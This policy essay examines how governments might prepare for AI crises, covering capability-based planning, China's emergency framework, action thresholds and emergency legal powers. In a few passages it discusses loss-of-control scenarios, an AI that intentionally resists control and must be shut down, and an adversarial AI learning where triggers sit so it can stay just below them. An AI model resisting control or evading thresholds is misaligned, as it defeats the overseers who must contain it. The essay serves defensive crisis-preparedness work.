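In 2025, RAND argued for planning before any loss of control of AI. According to Gruetzemacher's summary, one RAND report stressed readiness within organisations and coordination between them, and another outlined the institutions that a response plan would need. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose that governments first take two steps that require few resources. One is to name a lead institution, and if possible a particular office, for each type of AI crisis. The other is to check whether they already have working relationships with the AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators they would need. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British policy institute, showing that in the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, officials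 built such networks only once the crisis was under way.

Naming a lead did not do much on its own in the pandemic. HHS was the named lead in the Crimson Contagion exercise, but it could not give other departments tasks or pay them. Britain also had a lead department for pandemics. To be useful, a designation would have to specify what the lead may order, whose money it may spend and who decides when another department refuses.

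The case for standing contacts is simpler. Amazon's warning in June 2026 travelled fast partly by luck, which aviation doesn't need because the FAA has a permanent telephone conference. But officials on friendly terms with a company they speak to every week may find it harder to act against it, as the European participants did.

### Capability-based planning

Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments usually prepare by ranking threats by likelihood and harm and planning for those at the top. This works badly for AI because experts' forecasts differ so much. The British risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Defence and homeland security planners already use capability-based planning, in which they instead work out what a government would have to be able to do in many different futures.

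The method begins with a library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks with AI, and cyberattacks with AI. For each they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit all eight combinations. They did this to keep current worries from dominating the library, as terrorism did in the 2000s, when it was the subject of 12 of the 15 scenarios American planners used.

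They then define each capability as an action on a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For every scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions. Does the capability meet a need in this scenario? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can then apply whatever rule suits its attitude to risk.

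| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | It meets a need, with effectiveness of at least 2 and side effects of at most 2 |
| Decisive only | Its effectiveness is 3 and its side effects are at most 2 |
| Do no harm | Its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are 1 |
| No substitute | The response fails without it, and its effectiveness is at least 2 |
| Worst case | The same as "no substitute", but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

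A full assessment would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios. The pilot covered 13 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one. All but one of the 13 needed advance preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable. If a government had a 90 percent chance of having each of those 12 ready, independently of the others, it would have a 28 percent chance of having all of them ready.

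Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most rules. If a larger study confirms this, governments could start on both without first agreeing how likely each disaster is. But "mobilising institutions" is so broad that it would help a little with almost anything, which is what the no-regret rule rewards. Under the decisive-only rule, it counted in about one of the 28 scenarios, while containing models already in use counted in nine. A government that followed the first ranking might coordinate well but have no means of stopping a threat.

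Mengesha and colleagues call their results illustrative and do not hold strongly to the rankings. They rated the capabilities themselves, often guessing about actions that no state has tried. A government also cannot use the method to decide when to act.

### China's emergency plan

China has gone further than most countries in fitting AI into its ordinary emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides every emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Guidelines from September 2025 apply these phases to companies that offer generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four severity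 levels, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

Such a shared vocabulary would have helped the European cabinets, who had no agreed way of grading their crisis. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call China's preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped, because existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security. They want regulators to make developers test for dangerous abilities and commit to precautions at set thresholds. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already does something similar. Its "yellow lines" call for extra protection, and crossing a "red line" can stop a model's development or release.

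No public record shows how the AI guidelines work in an emergency, but China's earlier planning for epidemics suggests they could go unused. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built a national system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. Local health officials in Wuhan had superiors who disliked bad news, and The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals there had deferred to these officials, who kept early COVID-19 cases out of the system.

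### Thresholds that trigger action

AI companies have written thresholds into their safety policies that require certain protections once a model has a certain dangerous ability. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these policies bind only the company that wrote them, differ between companies and weaken under competition. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown conditional on rivals taking steps that Anthropic can verify.

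Mengesha suggests a public registry. A government body would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The registry would show, for example, that two companies were each relying on the other to cut off a rogue system.

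The European participants wanted thresholds mainly to stop arguing about definitions. But people can also argue about whether somebody has crossed a threshold. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the dangerous point was.

It is easier to agree on a trigger when the first response is cheap. Let p be the probability that a warning is real, with F and M the costs of a false alarm and an ignored threat, as before. Officials can act at once or check first. Checking catches a share c of false alarms but lets a share w of the harm happen in the meantime. If acting at once would prevent all the harm, and checking never dismisses a real threat, then acting without a check is better when

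p / (1 − p) > cF / (wM)

Similar reasoning gives a lower limit, below which even a check is not worth making because it might miss a false alarm. The table assumes that a check catches 90 percent of false alarms and that 10 percent of the harm occurs during the check.

| Action | Harm of a real threat compared with needless action | Check first if the probability is | Act without checking above |
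|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one cloud account | 100 times as bad | 0.1 to 8 percent | 8 percent |
| Shut down a power grid | Twice as bad | 5 to 82 percent | 82 percent |

The ratios are invented, but they support part of Gruetzemacher's distinction between accidents and an AI that intentionally resists control. For accidents, such as AI systems setting each other off, he recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" that operators can quickly reset. For an AI that resists control, he recommends deliberate steps with senior approval, from closer monitoring up to shutting down networks and finally cutting power. Operators should not undo a step until they have removed the threat, because the threat may otherwise start again.

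An intelligent adversary might also learn where the trigger is and stay just below it. Publishing the scenarios but keeping the filed responses confidential, as Mengesha allows, would partly address this.

Stock exchanges have tested automatic triggers. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7 percent in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. China introduced its own version in January 2016, with a pause at 5 percent and closure for the day at 7 percent. The two limits were so close together that, after a pause, investors rushed to sell before the market shut. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators dropped the rule. A trigger can therefore cause the panic it is meant to contain, and in China this flaw became clear only when the rule was used in a real market.

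Planners may also design a trigger for the wrong threat, as Britain did with influenza. One way to avoid this is to tie the trigger to the damage and identify the cause later, as the FAA did when it stopped departures in November 2026. However, such a trigger comes too late if the first visible damage is already catastrophic.

Decisions agreed in advance can still lead governments to act too hastily. A rule that required a quick response might have committed Kennedy to the air strike he first favoured in the missile crisis, and a checklist led Pacific Command to launch its plane needlessly in June 1980. Planners can avoid much of this by having a threshold trigger only the steps that need no reflection, such as calling the right people together, preserving records and warning the owners of affected systems. This gives leaders more time for the decision that needs thought.

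### Emergency powers

A trigger is of little use if no one has legal authority to act on it. Governments can pass a law during the emergency, interpret an existing one broadly, or create a power beforehand and leave it unused until stated conditions arise. The third option extends to a whole government the kind of advance authority Eisenhower gave his nuclear commanders.

The events of June 2026 strongly support creating a standing power over AI models, because export controls fitted the danger poorly. A law written for the purpose could have covered that danger, required written evidence and set out how the company could get its model back. The Coronavirus Act suggests that a bill drafted in advance may sometimes be enough, if the legislature can meet within a few days.

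Opponents reply that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies and to be used against people they were not meant for. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force, because American presidents can renew such declarations every year by issuing a notice. Congress can pass a resolution to end one, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 over the border with Mexico. Haste also causes errors. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act and found that all of them were wrong. A power over AI would be especially open to abuse, because a government could claim that a model made by a company it disliked was dangerous, and few outsiders could check the claim.

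Much depends on who has to approve an extension. The British act gave MPs a vote every six months on keeping its temporary powers, and most of those lapsed after two years. The American law lets the person who holds the power renew it. If an order against an AI model expired after 14 days unless a court extended it, the Commerce Department could still have shut down Fable 5 on the evening of June 12. To extend the order, it would have had to show a judge its evidence by June 26, four days before it lifted the controls.
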